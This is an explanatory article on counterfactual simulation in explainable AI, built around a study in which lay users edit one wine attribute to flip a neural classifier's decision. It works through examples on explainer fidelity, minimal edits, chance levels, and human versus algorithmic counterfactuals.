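# How lay users flip a classifier's decision by changing one input, and how explanations affect their edits

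## The task and the ideas behind it

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a person understands how an automatic system makes its decisions. The person sees one case and the system's decision on it, and has to find a change to the case that would change the decision. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, use the test mainly to compare explanations. If people find such changes more often after seeing one kind of explanation than another, they have probably learned more from the first kind.

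The system is usually a classifier, a model that puts each case into one of a fixed number of classes. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a wine is of high or low quality from a handful of chemical measurements, such as alcohol content. Each measurement is an attribute, meaning one input value of the case. The network predicted the recorded quality class for 85.0% of the wines left out of its training data. Its errors don't matter for the test, because participants have to work out what the classifier will predict, whether or not that prediction is right. The researchers renamed the two classes Type 1 and Type 2 to keep participants from relying on their own beliefs about wine.

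A neural network's calculation is too long to follow by eye, so the study showed participants one of two kinds of explainer, a simpler model that approximates the classifier. A weights explanation multiplies each attribute by a fixed factor and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the class. A rules explanation is a decision tree, which compares one attribute after another with a threshold until it reaches a class. Both are global, meaning that the factors or the tree stay the same for every wine. The participants were 340 lay users, without training in machine learning, from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

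### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to see on a small weights explanation with three attributes:

score = 2 × alcohol − 10 × vinegar taint + 8 × sulphates − 20

A positive score means Type 2 and a negative score means Type 1, which is also the convention in the study's tutorial. The factors and the constant are invented, to keep the sums easy. The attributes and their ranges come from the study's wine screen, where "vinegar taint" is the everyday name for acetic acid. Here is one wine, also invented, with its score:

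| Attribute | Range | This wine | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | 9.3 to 12.0 | 10 | 2 | +20 |
| Vinegar taint (g/L) | 0.31 to 0.745 | 0.6 | −10 | −6 |
| Sulphates (g/L) | 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.6 | 8 | +4.8 |
| Constant | | | | −20 |
| Score | | | | −1.2 |

The score is negative, so the explainer puts the wine in Type 1. Suppose the classifier does too. More alcohol or sulphates would push the wine towards Type 2, and more vinegar taint would push it further into Type 1. Across the full ranges of the three inputs, the score runs from −4.85 to 7.7, so this wine's score of −1.2 is fairly near zero, where the explainer's class changes.

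Using three attributes is a small simplification. The study gave each wine six, but the easier version of its weights explanation had only three nonzero factors.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The study's two tasks go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that researchers called a model interpretable more or less because it looked that way to them, and they proposed three levels of evidence instead. The most demanding is an experiment in a real application, for example with doctors who diagnose patients. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few attributes a model uses. The middle level consists of experiments in which people do simplified tasks. Lay people can take part in these, so more participants are available and the experiments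 cost less.

Both simulation tasks belong to that middle level. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and have to say what the model's output will be, regardless of what the correct output would have been. In counterfactual simulation they get an explanation, an input and the model's output, and the question is "what must be changed to change the method's prediction to a desired output". For the wine above, forward simulation means working out that the classifier will say Type 1. Counterfactual simulation starts from the knowledge that it said Type 1 and asks for a change that would produce Type 2. (With only two classes, the desired output is simply the other one.)

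Counterfactual simulation requires more of participants than forward simulation, where someone guessing between two classes will be right about half the time. The participant has to choose an attribute, a direction and a distance, and can get any of them wrong. Each of the three wine attributes can go up or down, so there are six ways to begin, and three of them move this wine further into Type 1.

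Much research studies only the forward task. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a separate paper by the same team, is one example, on the ground that people need to anticipate a system before they can work well with it. One reason it gives for using lay people is that experts could answer from knowledge of the subject without looking at the explanation. The researchers therefore chose topics, including wine, that they expected their student participants to know little about.

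### Producing, judging and reading a counterfactual

Doshi-Velez and Kim ended their definition of counterfactual simulation with the words "and related variants", which left room for other tasks. Later researchers have used the word "counterfactual" for studies in which participants do quite different things.

In the task Doshi-Velez and Kim described, the participant decides which input to change and what value to give it. Given the Type 1 wine, a participant might raise the alcohol from 10 to 10.7, which brings the explainer's score to 0.2. *Rules or Weights?* uses this task. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version for text in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, where people rewrote documents to lower a model's confidence in the class it had predicted.

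Other studies supply the change and ask the participant to judge its effect. In the wine example, the participant would be told that the alcohol goes from 10 to 10.4 and asked which type the classifier will now predict. The explainer's score is −0.4, so the answer is still Type 1, provided that the classifier agrees with the explainer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) noted that Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted users to edit inputs themselves. They instead had users predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs, because that is easier to do at scale than collecting "creative responses". This is a fair practical reason, since a prediction has only two possible values and the experimenter can prepare the answer key in advance, whereas the experimenter has to run every edit that a participant invents through the model to see whether it worked.

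Doshi-Velez and Kim had made the same change in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which they wrote with Lage, Chen and others. The study tested people on invented rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens. In the task the paper calls counterfactual, participants learned that one observation about the alien had changed and had to say whether the alien would now feel differently about the system's recommendation. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a loan applicant must decide whether ten more points on a credit score would change an AI's recommendation. Only one attribute changes there, as in the wine study, but the applicant doesn't choose the size of the change.

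In research on language models, participants have mostly judged how a model will respond to an altered input rather than editing the input themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question with a model's answer and asked them to guess its answer to an altered question. One sample pair changes "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to the same question about a sports car. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as predicting what a model does with an altered input, and describes recent work in which a language model replaces the human judge. In a 2026 paper, the term therefore probably refers to judging unless the paper describes people making edits.

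There is also a multiple-choice version, somewhere between producing and judging. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, describe a questionnaire about a neural network that detects when students "game" an algebra tutoring program, that is, try to get through it without learning. Participants see a short stretch of a student's actions and the network's verdict on it, and then pick the one change from a list that would alter the verdict. The options add or remove a single feature of a single action. For the wine, the list might read:

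- raise alcohol to 10.5
- lower vinegar taint to 0.5
- raise sulphates to 0.8

The explainer's scores are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4, so the change in sulphates is the right answer. The question is worded almost the same as the production task, but a participant can solve it by judging the options one at a time, without having to think of a change. A participant who guesses also has a one in three chance of being right here.

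In the remaining use of the word, a machine states both the change and its effect, and the person only reads them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. They define a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the values of certain variables and the resulting score, then other values for those variables that would have led to a different score if all other variables had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, an idea they take from the "closest possible world" in philosophy. For the wine task, an explanation of this kind would be: "With 10.7% alcohol instead of 10%, this wine would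 have been Type 2."

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they stressed that none of this requires explaining the system's inner logic. They also thought several different counterfactuals might help a person more than the single closest one, since some circumstances are easier to change than others.

A person reading a counterfactual explanation has no problem to solve, so a study has to measure something else, often the reader's opinion. In *iFlip* (2026), participants rated sentences that a model had rewritten to get a different classification. The instructions gave the example of a film review in which "boring" becomes "great", and stressed that what must change is the model's predicted label, not the true label. The same criterion applies whether people write the edits themselves or judge them.

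Results from one of these activities don't carry over to another without further evidence. Someone who can read that 10.7% alcohol would have been enough, or check it when asked, may not know how to find that value.

### The editing screen

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues prepared participants for the editing task with a page that described each attribute and gave its lowest and highest values. A tutorial then introduced the display, a table with one row per attribute and a black bar next to each value to show whether it is low or high. For the weights explanation, the tutorial added the factors, each attribute's contribution and the total, much as in the table above. For the rules explanation, it showed a flowchart that is read from the top, going left when the attribute is below the cut-off and right when it is above.

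The tutorial warned that the explainer might disagree with the classifier, and suggested concentrating on attributes that usually make a large contribution. Comprehension questions followed. In addition to the 340 people in the study, the researchers turned away 300 whose answers showed that they hadn't understood the display. Both the hint and the screening matter when judging from this study how lay users reason when left to themselves.

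The main part started with 40 trials of forward simulation, which participants completed before their first edit. After each trial, they saw the classifier's actual prediction.

In the next 40 trials, participants made edits. The screen showed a case's attribute values, the classifier's current prediction, and sliders for changing the values. Half of the trials also showed the explanation, and in the other half participants had to rely on memory. They were told to change exactly one attribute "just enough" for the AI to make the opposite prediction, and to make large changes "only if necessary".

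Participants may change only one attribute, to keep the task simple, and this rules out some otherwise natural edits. Raising the example wine's alcohol to 10.4 alone, or its sulphates to 0.7 alone, leaves the score at −0.4. Doing both brings it to 0.4, but participants aren't allowed to do that. Wachter and colleagues did allow explanations that change several variables together, such as income and career.

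Participants read at the start of the editing session that they won't find out whether their edits succeed. In an earlier study, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues let people watch the model's prediction change as they typed, so they could find a successful edit by trial and error. Without feedback, participants can't do this, so their edits show fairly directly what they already believed about the classifier. But mistaken beliefs can last the whole session. A participant who wrongly thinks that more alcohol makes a wine Type 1 could move the alcohol slider the wrong way 40 times without discovering the mistake.

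On this screen, the example wine would appear with alcohol at 10, vinegar taint at 0.6, sulphates at 0.6 and a prediction of Type 1. In a trial with the weights explanation, the participant would also see the factors 2, −10 and 8 and the constant of −20. Suppose the participant drags alcohol to 10.7 and submits the edit. By the explainer's arithmetic, the score is now 0.2 above the threshold, which is enough to flip the decision. The neural network's prediction may not change, but the participant goes on to the next wine without finding out.

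## What makes an edit successful

An edit succeeds if the classifier puts the edited case in the other class. Write f for the classifier, x for the original case and x′ for the case after the edit. The condition is then

f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran the submitted edits through their neural network and measured accuracy as the share of trials that met this condition:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[f(x′ₖ) ≠ f(xₖ)]

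Here N is the number of trials, k is the trial index, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A participant who flips the classifier's decision for 14 of 40 wines has an accuracy of 35%. The formula doesn't include the size of the edit, so an edit that goes far past the boundary counts as much as one that barely crosses it.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to language models that edit a case to explain their own prediction. They call an edit valid if it passes. They show the model the edited case in a new conversation so that its earlier answer can't influence the new one.

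An edit's success depends only on the prediction. Raising the alcohol value may move a wine into the high-quality class, but this doesn't show how to make better wine. Lay people can easily overlook this distinction. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, told participants that an AI had predicted a salary below £30,000 for their friend Tom. Some participants also read what would have changed the prediction, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Across the nine factors tested, these participants were more willing to recommend such changes as a way to raise Tom's salary than those who saw only the prediction.

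### Flipping the explainer and flipping the classifier

 

An edit that changes the input x to x′ flips the explainer g if g(x′) is the class the participant was aiming for, and it flips the classifier f if f(x′) is that class.

The example wine has 10% alcohol and a score of −1.2, and the explainer's class changes when alcohol passes 10.6%. Suppose the neural network's class changes only above 10.9%. A participant who works through the arithmetic and sets alcohol to 10.61% gets a score of 0.02. The explainer now classifies the wine as Type 2, but the network still classifies it as Type 1, so the edit fails. A less careful participant who drags the slider to 11% succeeds. If the network's class changed at 10.4% instead, an edit to 10.5% would succeed even though the explainer's score would still be −0.2.

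Flipping the explainer's prediction tests whether a participant can read or remember the explanation and work backwards from it. Flipping the classifier's prediction also depends on how well the explainer describes the classifier at that point, which the participant can't control. Bin Rawshan and colleagues use the classifier as their main standard. This fits the purpose of the test, since people want an explanation in order to understand the classifier, but a low score can result from an inaccurate explainer. In the study's computer simulations of users, every strategy flipped the explainer's prediction more often than the classifier's.

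Programs that generate counterfactual explanations can avoid the problem. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that they use the classifier itself to search for a change to the input, so any flip they find is real.

### Why 90% fidelity guarantees little

The researchers chose the cases so that the explainer and classifier agreed on 90% of them, or about 36 in a session of 40. In the other four, the explainer already puts the unedited wine in the target class, so users can't tell from its score how far to move a slider. The score can also mislead users in the 36, because the explainer and classifier agreed on the unedited wines and may disagree after an edit.

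The alcohol slider for the example wine runs from 9.3 to 12.0. The explainer's boundary is at 10.6 and the classifier's is at 10.9, so the two models agree on 89% of the slider. But someone who follows the explainer and the instruction to change "just enough" will stop right after 10.6, where the models disagree. If the classifier's boundary lies beyond the explainer's for half of the wines and before it for the other half, edits that barely cross the explainer's boundary will fail about half of the time. Moving the boundaries closer together helps only once the gap between them is smaller than the distance by which the participant passes the explainer's boundary.

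Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much agreement depends on location, using an artificial problem with two attributes. Burger trained a neural network, picked 50 points where it was almost exactly undecided between the classes, and fitted a separate simple explainer around each. The measure was the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, averaged over random test points. It came to 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen point, 0.0838 from there to 0.7, and 0.0437 further out. The overall figure weights each region by its share of the test points:

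0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.0535

Disagreement near the boundary was therefore about twice the overall figure, which was little affected because only 4.3% of the test points were that close. The ratio may differ in the wine study, where one explainer covers all wines and fidelity is measured by comparing classes rather than probabilities. But there too, a high overall figure can come mostly from easy cases.

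An explainer can be made more accurate near a case by fitting it around the closest point where the classifier's decision differs. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, studied LIME, a popular method that approximates a classifier around one case with a weighted sum of the inputs. In the three cases they examined in detail, the approximation was worse close to the case than over a wide area. They then fitted the weighted sum around the nearest point of the other class instead. On credit data, this raised the approximation's average agreement with the classifier near the case from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A global explainer, like those in the wine study, can't be fitted to individual cases in this way.

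Moving one slider may flip the classifier's decision several times, whereas a weighted sum's decision can flip at most once. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a loan applicant who is using 99% of the available credit. The model would approve this applicant at 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. A larger change in the right direction can therefore undo a successful edit.

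Models that predict equally well can have different decision boundaries. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports experiments in which changing only a model's final classification step moved the boundary and changed which edits succeeded, while predictive performance stayed about the same. So we can infer little from the wine network's 85.0% accuracy about which edits will flip its decision.

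Asking for small edits can lower success even without an explainer. Mayne and colleagues asked seven language models from 2024 and 2025 to predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then to edit the case to change their own prediction. On average, 97.14% of the edits succeeded. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, this fell to 36.30%, mostly because the edits were too small to cross the decision boundary.

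### Cases that no single edit can flip

Some edits fail whatever value the user picks, because changing the chosen attribute can't raise the score enough to flip the decision. For example, a wine with the least alcohol (9.3), the most vinegar taint (0.745) and the least sulphates (0.5) has a score of −4.85. Lowering vinegar taint all the way to 0.31 brings the score to −0.5, and raising sulphates to 0.85 brings it to −2.05, so neither edit is enough. Raising alcohol to 11.73 brings the score to 0.01 and flips the explainer's decision.

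In a weighted sum, the most an attribute can add to the score is the size of its factor times the distance to the favourable end of its slider. For this wine, that is 5.4 for alcohol, 4.35 for vinegar taint and 2.8 for sulphates. If the explainer's constant were −22 instead of −20, the wine would start at −6.85 and no single edit would be enough, but changing alcohol and vinegar taint together would be.

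Even with the original constant, some high-scoring wines cannot be reclassified by changing one attribute. The highest possible score is 7.7, and changing one attribute can lower it by at most 5.4, so a wine with that score stays in Type 2 whichever attribute the participant changes.

Research on recourse studies the same question for people who want to reverse a decision about themselves. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) showed in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a classifier based on a weighted sum can leave some people without recourse if its attributes have limits and at least one can't change. The wine task meets both conditions because the sliders have ends and, once a participant has picked an attribute, the others are fixed.

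Failing to find a flip doesn't prove that none exists, as *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) stresses, because the search may have missed it. But when only one attribute changes at a time, a researcher can easily check every possible edit by running the classifier at every slider position for each of the six attributes.

Cheon and colleagues counted this for three lending datasets and three types of model. Among applicants whom a model turned down, the share who could reverse the decision by changing one attribute ranged from 25.3% to 93.2%. In one of the nine combinations of dataset and model, 41.0% could do it with one attribute, 36.8% needed at least two, and 22.2% couldn't do it at all. These figures exclude changes applicants can't make, such as to their age, so they aren't estimates for wine, where users can move every slider freely. But they show that the share can be far below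 100% and varies a lot with the data and the model.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't report how many of their cases a single edit could flip, so the highest possible accuracy in their study is unknown. If only 30 of a participant's 40 cases could be flipped, that participant could score at most 75%.

### What guessing would achieve

Bin Rawshan and colleagues give a chance level of 50% for forward simulation but none for editing. They include a random baseline for which of the six attributes people pick, but picking an attribute is only part of an edit. There is no reason to expect a chance level of 50% for editing, because a random edit can fail in more ways than a guess between two classes.

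The natural way to compute a chance level is to pick an attribute at random, put its slider in a random position and check whether the class changes. For a single attribute, the probability of a flip is what Cheon and colleagues call its responsiveness score. The chance level for a case is the average of these scores over all attributes. For the example wine, judged by the explainer, it works out as follows:

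| Attribute | Positions that flip the wine | Slider range | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | above 10.6 | 9.3 to 12.0 | 52% |
| Vinegar taint (g/L) | below 0.48 | 0.31 to 0.745 | 39% |
| Sulphates (g/L) | above 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.85 | 29% |
| Average | | | 40% |

Adding three attributes that had no effect on the score would lower the average to 20%. For the wine that starts at −4.85, the chance of success is about 3% even with three attributes, because only the last tenth of the alcohol slider flips the decision. A chance level for the whole study would be the average over all its cases, calculated with the neural network instead of the explainer.

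Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people were less accurate at editing than at forward simulation. The researchers attribute this to the inverse reasoning that editing requires. They may well be right, but the raw percentages aren't enough to show it, because guessing probably succeeds less often in the editing task and some of the cases may have been impossible.

Beating random guessing also takes little knowledge of the classifier. Under the example explainer, setting alcohol to 12.0 flips the decision for every Type 1 wine, so a participant who learned only that one fact could get all of those wines right.

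### Other ways to judge an edit

If an edit succeeds only by flipping the decision, a near miss earns no credit. Raising the example wine's alcohol from 10 to 10.55 brings the score from −1.2 to −0.1, but this counts no more than an edit in the wrong direction. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues measured how far edits to text lowered the classifier's confidence in its original class. This measure gives credit for near misses, including where no flip is possible. However, confidence usually keeps falling beyond the boundary, so in a task like the wine study the measure rewards the large changes that participants are supposed to avoid.

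Other criteria concern the edited case itself. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires an edited image to look realistic and very similar images to get the new class too. The second requirement protects against flips that depend on a quirk of the model, but it conflicts with changing the input just enough to flip the class. If the classifier's boundary is at 10.9 and a wine is edited to 10.91, a very similar wine at 10.89 still gets the original class.

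The wine sliders keep each value within a normal range, but the combination of values can still be unusual. Burger tested this on breast tumour data by randomly changing two measurements. When the changes didn't preserve the near-perfect correlation between a tumour's radius and perimeter, 66.4% of the resulting cases were unusual compared with real ones, against 11.7% when they did. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, preserving the correlation made almost no difference. Single-attribute edits carry the same risk because they change one value without changing the values related to it.

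An edit meant as advice also has to be acceptable to the person who would carry it out. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that users often rejected suggestions that changed an attribute by more than they considered reasonable. Acceptability is a poor standard for a test of understanding, because someone can know what change would flip the classifier's decision and still find that change unreasonable.

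For text, researchers usually want an edit to keep as much of the original meaning as possible, since anyone can flip a classifier by writing about something else. The rating instructions in *iFlip* include a business news item in which "won an international innovation award" becomes "won the World Cup". The model's label changes from Business to Sports, so the edit succeeds by the formula at the start of this section, but the suggested score is only 1 or 2 because the change is unrealistic.

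## What makes an edit minimal, and whether people make small edits

An edit can be small because it changes few attributes or because it changes an attribute only slightly. Each edit in the wine task changes exactly one attribute, so edits can be compared only by the size of that change.

When an edit changes only one attribute, the two measures researchers usually use to combine changes give the same result. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L2 distance takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Changes of 3 and 4 to two attributes give an L1 distance of 7 and an L2 distance of 5, but a single change of 3 gives a distance of 3 on both measures.

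### Comparing changes in different units

The explainer's score for the example wine is −1.2. A participant can bring it to zero by raising alcohol by 0.6 percentage points, lowering vinegar taint by 0.12 g/L or raising sulphates by 0.15 g/L. The change in vinegar taint is the smallest number, but the same change in milligrams per litre would be 120, by far the largest. Ranking the changes therefore requires a common scale.

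The simplest way is to divide each change by the attribute's range:

scaled change = |x′ − x| / (highest value − lowest value)

For alcohol, dividing the edit by the range gives 0.6 / 2.7, or 22%. On a slider, this is the share of the track that the handle moves across, which is probably close to how a participant would judge the size of a change. The weakness of range scaling is that the range depends entirely on two extreme values. If one unusually strong wine extended the alcohol slider to 14, the range would grow from 2.7 to 4.7, and the same edit would shrink from 22% to 13%.

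Wachter and colleagues proposed a distance for counterfactual explanations that depends less on extremes:

distance = Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

Here k is the attribute and MAD is its median absolute deviation, which is the median of the cases' distances from the attribute's median. If five wines have 9.5, 9.8, 10, 10.4 and 11.8% alcohol, the median is 10, the distances from it are 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 1.8, and the MAD is 0.4. An edit of 0.6 percentage points then has a size of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the strongest wine had 14% alcohol, the MAD would still be 0.4.

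Wachter and colleagues showed why scaling matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the smallest changes that would give a student an average prediction. Without scaling, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and exam score from 18.3 to 20.6, even though American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grade averages vary over a few points and exam scores over dozens, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

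The choice of scale can also change which edit counts as minimal. If the MAD were 0.4 for alcohol and 0.1 for vinegar taint, the vinegar taint edit would be smaller, with a size of 1.2 against 1.5 for alcohol. With range scaling, the alcohol edit is smaller, at 22% against 28% for vinegar taint. Neither order is wrong, and Wachter and colleagues offered their distance only as a first choice, to be adapted to the subject and the task. Their distance also can't be computed for many yes-or-no attributes. If most mushrooms in a dataset don't bruise, the MAD of "bruises" is 0, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

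Range scaling seems the better choice for the wine task. Participants know where each slider ends, but they can learn how the values are distributed only from the wines they see.

### The smallest edit under a weighted sum

Write S for the score of the unedited wine, w for the factor of the attribute that the participant changes, and R for that attribute's range. Changing the attribute by Δ changes the score by w × Δ. The score reaches zero when S + w × Δ = 0, which gives

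Δ = −S / w

Dividing the size of this change by the range gives the scaled change:

|Δ| / R = |S| / (|w| × R)

For the example wine, |S| is 1.2:

| Attribute | Factor | Range | Factor × range, ignoring the sign | Change needed | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | +0.6 | 22% |
| Vinegar taint (g/L) | −10 | 0.435 | 4.35 | −0.12 | 28% |
| Sulphates (g/L) | 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 | +0.15 | 43% |

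These changes bring the score exactly to zero, so an edit has to go slightly further to flip the decision. In practice, the slider's smallest step determines how much further.

Since |S| is the same for all three attributes, the best attribute is the one with the largest factor times range, which is how much the score changes when the slider moves from one end to the other. This product is the same for every wine, so alcohol is always the best choice unless its slider has too little room. For example, a wine with 9.5% alcohol, 0.31 g/L of vinegar taint and 0.85 g/L of sulphates has a score of 2.7. Alcohol would have to fall by 1.35 to make it Type 1, but the slider ends after 0.2. The smallest edit is then to raise vinegar taint by a little over 0.27, or 62% of its range.

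People don't necessarily look for the attribute with the largest product of factor and range. Before their main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 university students to think aloud while they edited cases. Those who did the arithmetic picked the attribute with the largest factor. In the example, that is vinegar taint, which has to change by 28% of its range, only slightly more than the 22% needed for the best attribute. In other cases, the attribute with the largest factor may not be able to flip the decision. For example, an attribute with a factor of −20 and a range of only 0.05 can't change the score by more than 1, which isn't enough to flip the decision for this wine.

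The size of a factor also depends on the units. If vinegar taint were measured in milligrams per litre, its factor would be −0.01, the smallest of the three instead of the largest, but factor times range would still be 4.35. A participant who goes by the factors alone is therefore partly responding to the units the researchers used.

Because a decision tree has no factors to divide by, a researcher looks for the minimal edit to an attribute by moving its value just past each threshold at which the tree tests it and checking which class the tree gives. The minimal edit is the smallest of these changes that gives the other class. For the neural network, a researcher has to try the slider positions.

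### Why the smallest edits often fail

All this assumes that the participant knows where the class changes. But the classifier's boundary may differ from the explainer's, so the participant has to guess how far past the believed boundary to go. A simple model gives the probability that an edit of a given size will change the class.

Suppose the classifier's boundary lies a distance D beyond the believed one, where a negative D means that it comes earlier. Let D follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the participant goes past the believed boundary by a margin m, the edit succeeds when D is smaller than m. The probability of this is

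P(D < m) = Φ(m / s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If s is 0.3 percentage points of alcohol, the example wine gives:

| Margin | New alcohol value (%) | Share of range moved | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 22% | 50% |
| 0.15 (half of s) | 10.75 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.3 (s) | 10.9 | 33% | 84% |
| 0.6 (twice s) | 11.2 | 44% | 98% |

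The first 0.3 of margin adds 34 percentage points to the chance of success, and the next 0.3 adds only 14. A participant who wants to be almost certain has to make an edit twice as large as the explainer suggests.

The model ignores the participant's knowledge that the classifier currently puts the wine in Type 1. This hardly matters for the example wine, because it only rules out boundaries below 10%, which were unlikely anyway. It matters more for an otherwise identical wine with 10.5% alcohol. The explainer's boundary is still at 10.6%, and the classifier's can't be below 10.5%, so most of the remaining possibilities lie above 10.6%. An edit with no margin then succeeds only about 21% of the time, and one with a margin of s about 75%. So an edit with no margin is most likely to fail on the wines that seem to need the smallest edits.

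The instructions in the wine study don't specify how important a flip is compared with a small change. Since the accuracy score counts only flips, a participant who ignored the request for small changes could score higher than one who followed it. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated users, larger margins raised accuracy whichever way of reasoning the simulated users followed. The researchers concluded that the explainer's boundaries differ substantially from the classifier's, and that the best edits often have to disregard the explainer's boundary.

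Low accuracy can thus come partly from participants following the instruction to keep their edits small. Participants with the rules explanation made smaller changes than the others, which matters when comparing their accuracy. Reporting each participant's accuracy alongside the size of their edits would help.

### How people edit misclassified images

Programs that generate counterfactual explanations usually look for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision, on the assumption that people find such explanations plausible. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* by asking people to produce counterfactuals and comparing them with those from four programs.

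The main study used a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.93% accuracy. The researchers randomly chose 50 of the 107 test images it got wrong. Forty-two computer science students each edited all 50 with a simple tool for drawing and erasing. For each image, they read the correct digit and the network's wrong label, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. Half of the students had to make changes that would help the network label the image correctly, and the other half had to make "the smallest possible changes needed" for this.

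The researchers measured the L1 and L2 distances between the original and edited images across all pixels. Three of the four programs, including one that uses the method of Wachter and colleagues, made significantly smaller changes than the students. The fourth, Revise, rebuilds the image with a model that has learned what digits look like. Its changes were larger than the students' in L1 distance and about the same in L2 distance.

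The students who had read the instruction to make small edits changed the images significantly less than the other students, by both distances. They still changed the images more than the programs designed to minimise changes did.

The students' edits also went well past the network's decision boundary. The network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.94 after a student's edit and 0.62 after an edit by the method of Wachter and colleagues. It was only 0.33 after an edit by Revise, even though Revise changed the images about as much as the students did. So a large change isn't enough to produce high confidence, and the students must have been changing the right features.

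Delaney and colleagues argue that people move an image towards a prototype, a typical member of the class they are aiming for. The students' digits were closer to prototypes of the correct class than any program's, by a measure of how similar two images are for the network. The evidence from training a simple classifier on the edited images is weaker, since the students' images scored 50.05 and the best program's 49.25, on a scale where 100 would match a classifier trained on 50 prototypes.

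In a smaller pilot study, five people edited 30 doodles that another network had misclassified. The network took a helicopter for a mushroom, and people added rotor blades. It also labelled an unfinished pizza a mushroom, and people drew in what was missing. The programs typically altered a scattering of pixels that a viewer would barely notice. Adding rotor blades changes far more of the image but is a single change to the object, which illustrates what a "meaningful" edit looks like. Five participants are too few to tell us much about people in general.

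To compare people with programs, the researchers averaged all participants' versions of each image into one, which affects both findings. An average can't be further from the original than the individual versions are on average, so this step can only have made people's edits look smaller. It therefore doesn't undermine the finding that people make large edits. But averaging also smooths out individual quirks, so the result may resemble a typical digit more than any one student's drawing did.

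The task may have encouraged large edits too. In a later summary of the work, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) propose that differences in "explanation goals" account for the gap between people and programs. The students were supposed to help a program that had made a mistake, and someone who wants to show what a 5 looks like has good reason to draw a clear one rather than a barely sufficient one.

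The wine task differs on several of these points. Participants are asked for a small change on every trial, so the students who were given the same request are the better comparison. Few participants know what distinguishes a Type 2 wine, beyond what they learned in the first 40 trials, whereas everyone knows what a 5 looks like. Participants can also change only one attribute, which isn't enough to produce a typical Type 2 wine, while someone editing a digit with a pen can change as much of it as they like.

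### What people change in imagination

Psychologists have for decades studied the related question of which facts people change when they imagine a different outcome. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) gave students a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car at an intersection, and asked them to continue the thought "If only..." as his family might.

About 60 students read each of two versions of the story. In one, Mr Jones left work at the usual time but took an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. People preferred to replace the unusual detail with a normal one. When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route in their first answer and 2 changed the departure time. When the time was unusual, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time.

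Mr Jones would have been safe if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, a tiny change by any measure of distance, but nobody wrote this. Kahneman and Tversky considered the result typical, and thought that people don't mentally undo an event by replacing one arbitrary value of a continuous quantity with another.

They borrowed terms from cross-country skiing to describe imagined changes. A "downhill" change removes something surprising, an "uphill" change introduces something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely. Downhill changes were common in the students' answers, uphill changes were rare, and horizontal changes didn't occur. The psychological distance from an exception to the norm is therefore shorter than the distance back. Range scaling and the MAD distance have no such asymmetry, since moving alcohol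 from 10 to 11.5 counts as much as moving it from 11.5 to 10. A participant who tries to change a wine "as little as possible" may therefore judge the size of an edit differently from the researcher who measures it.

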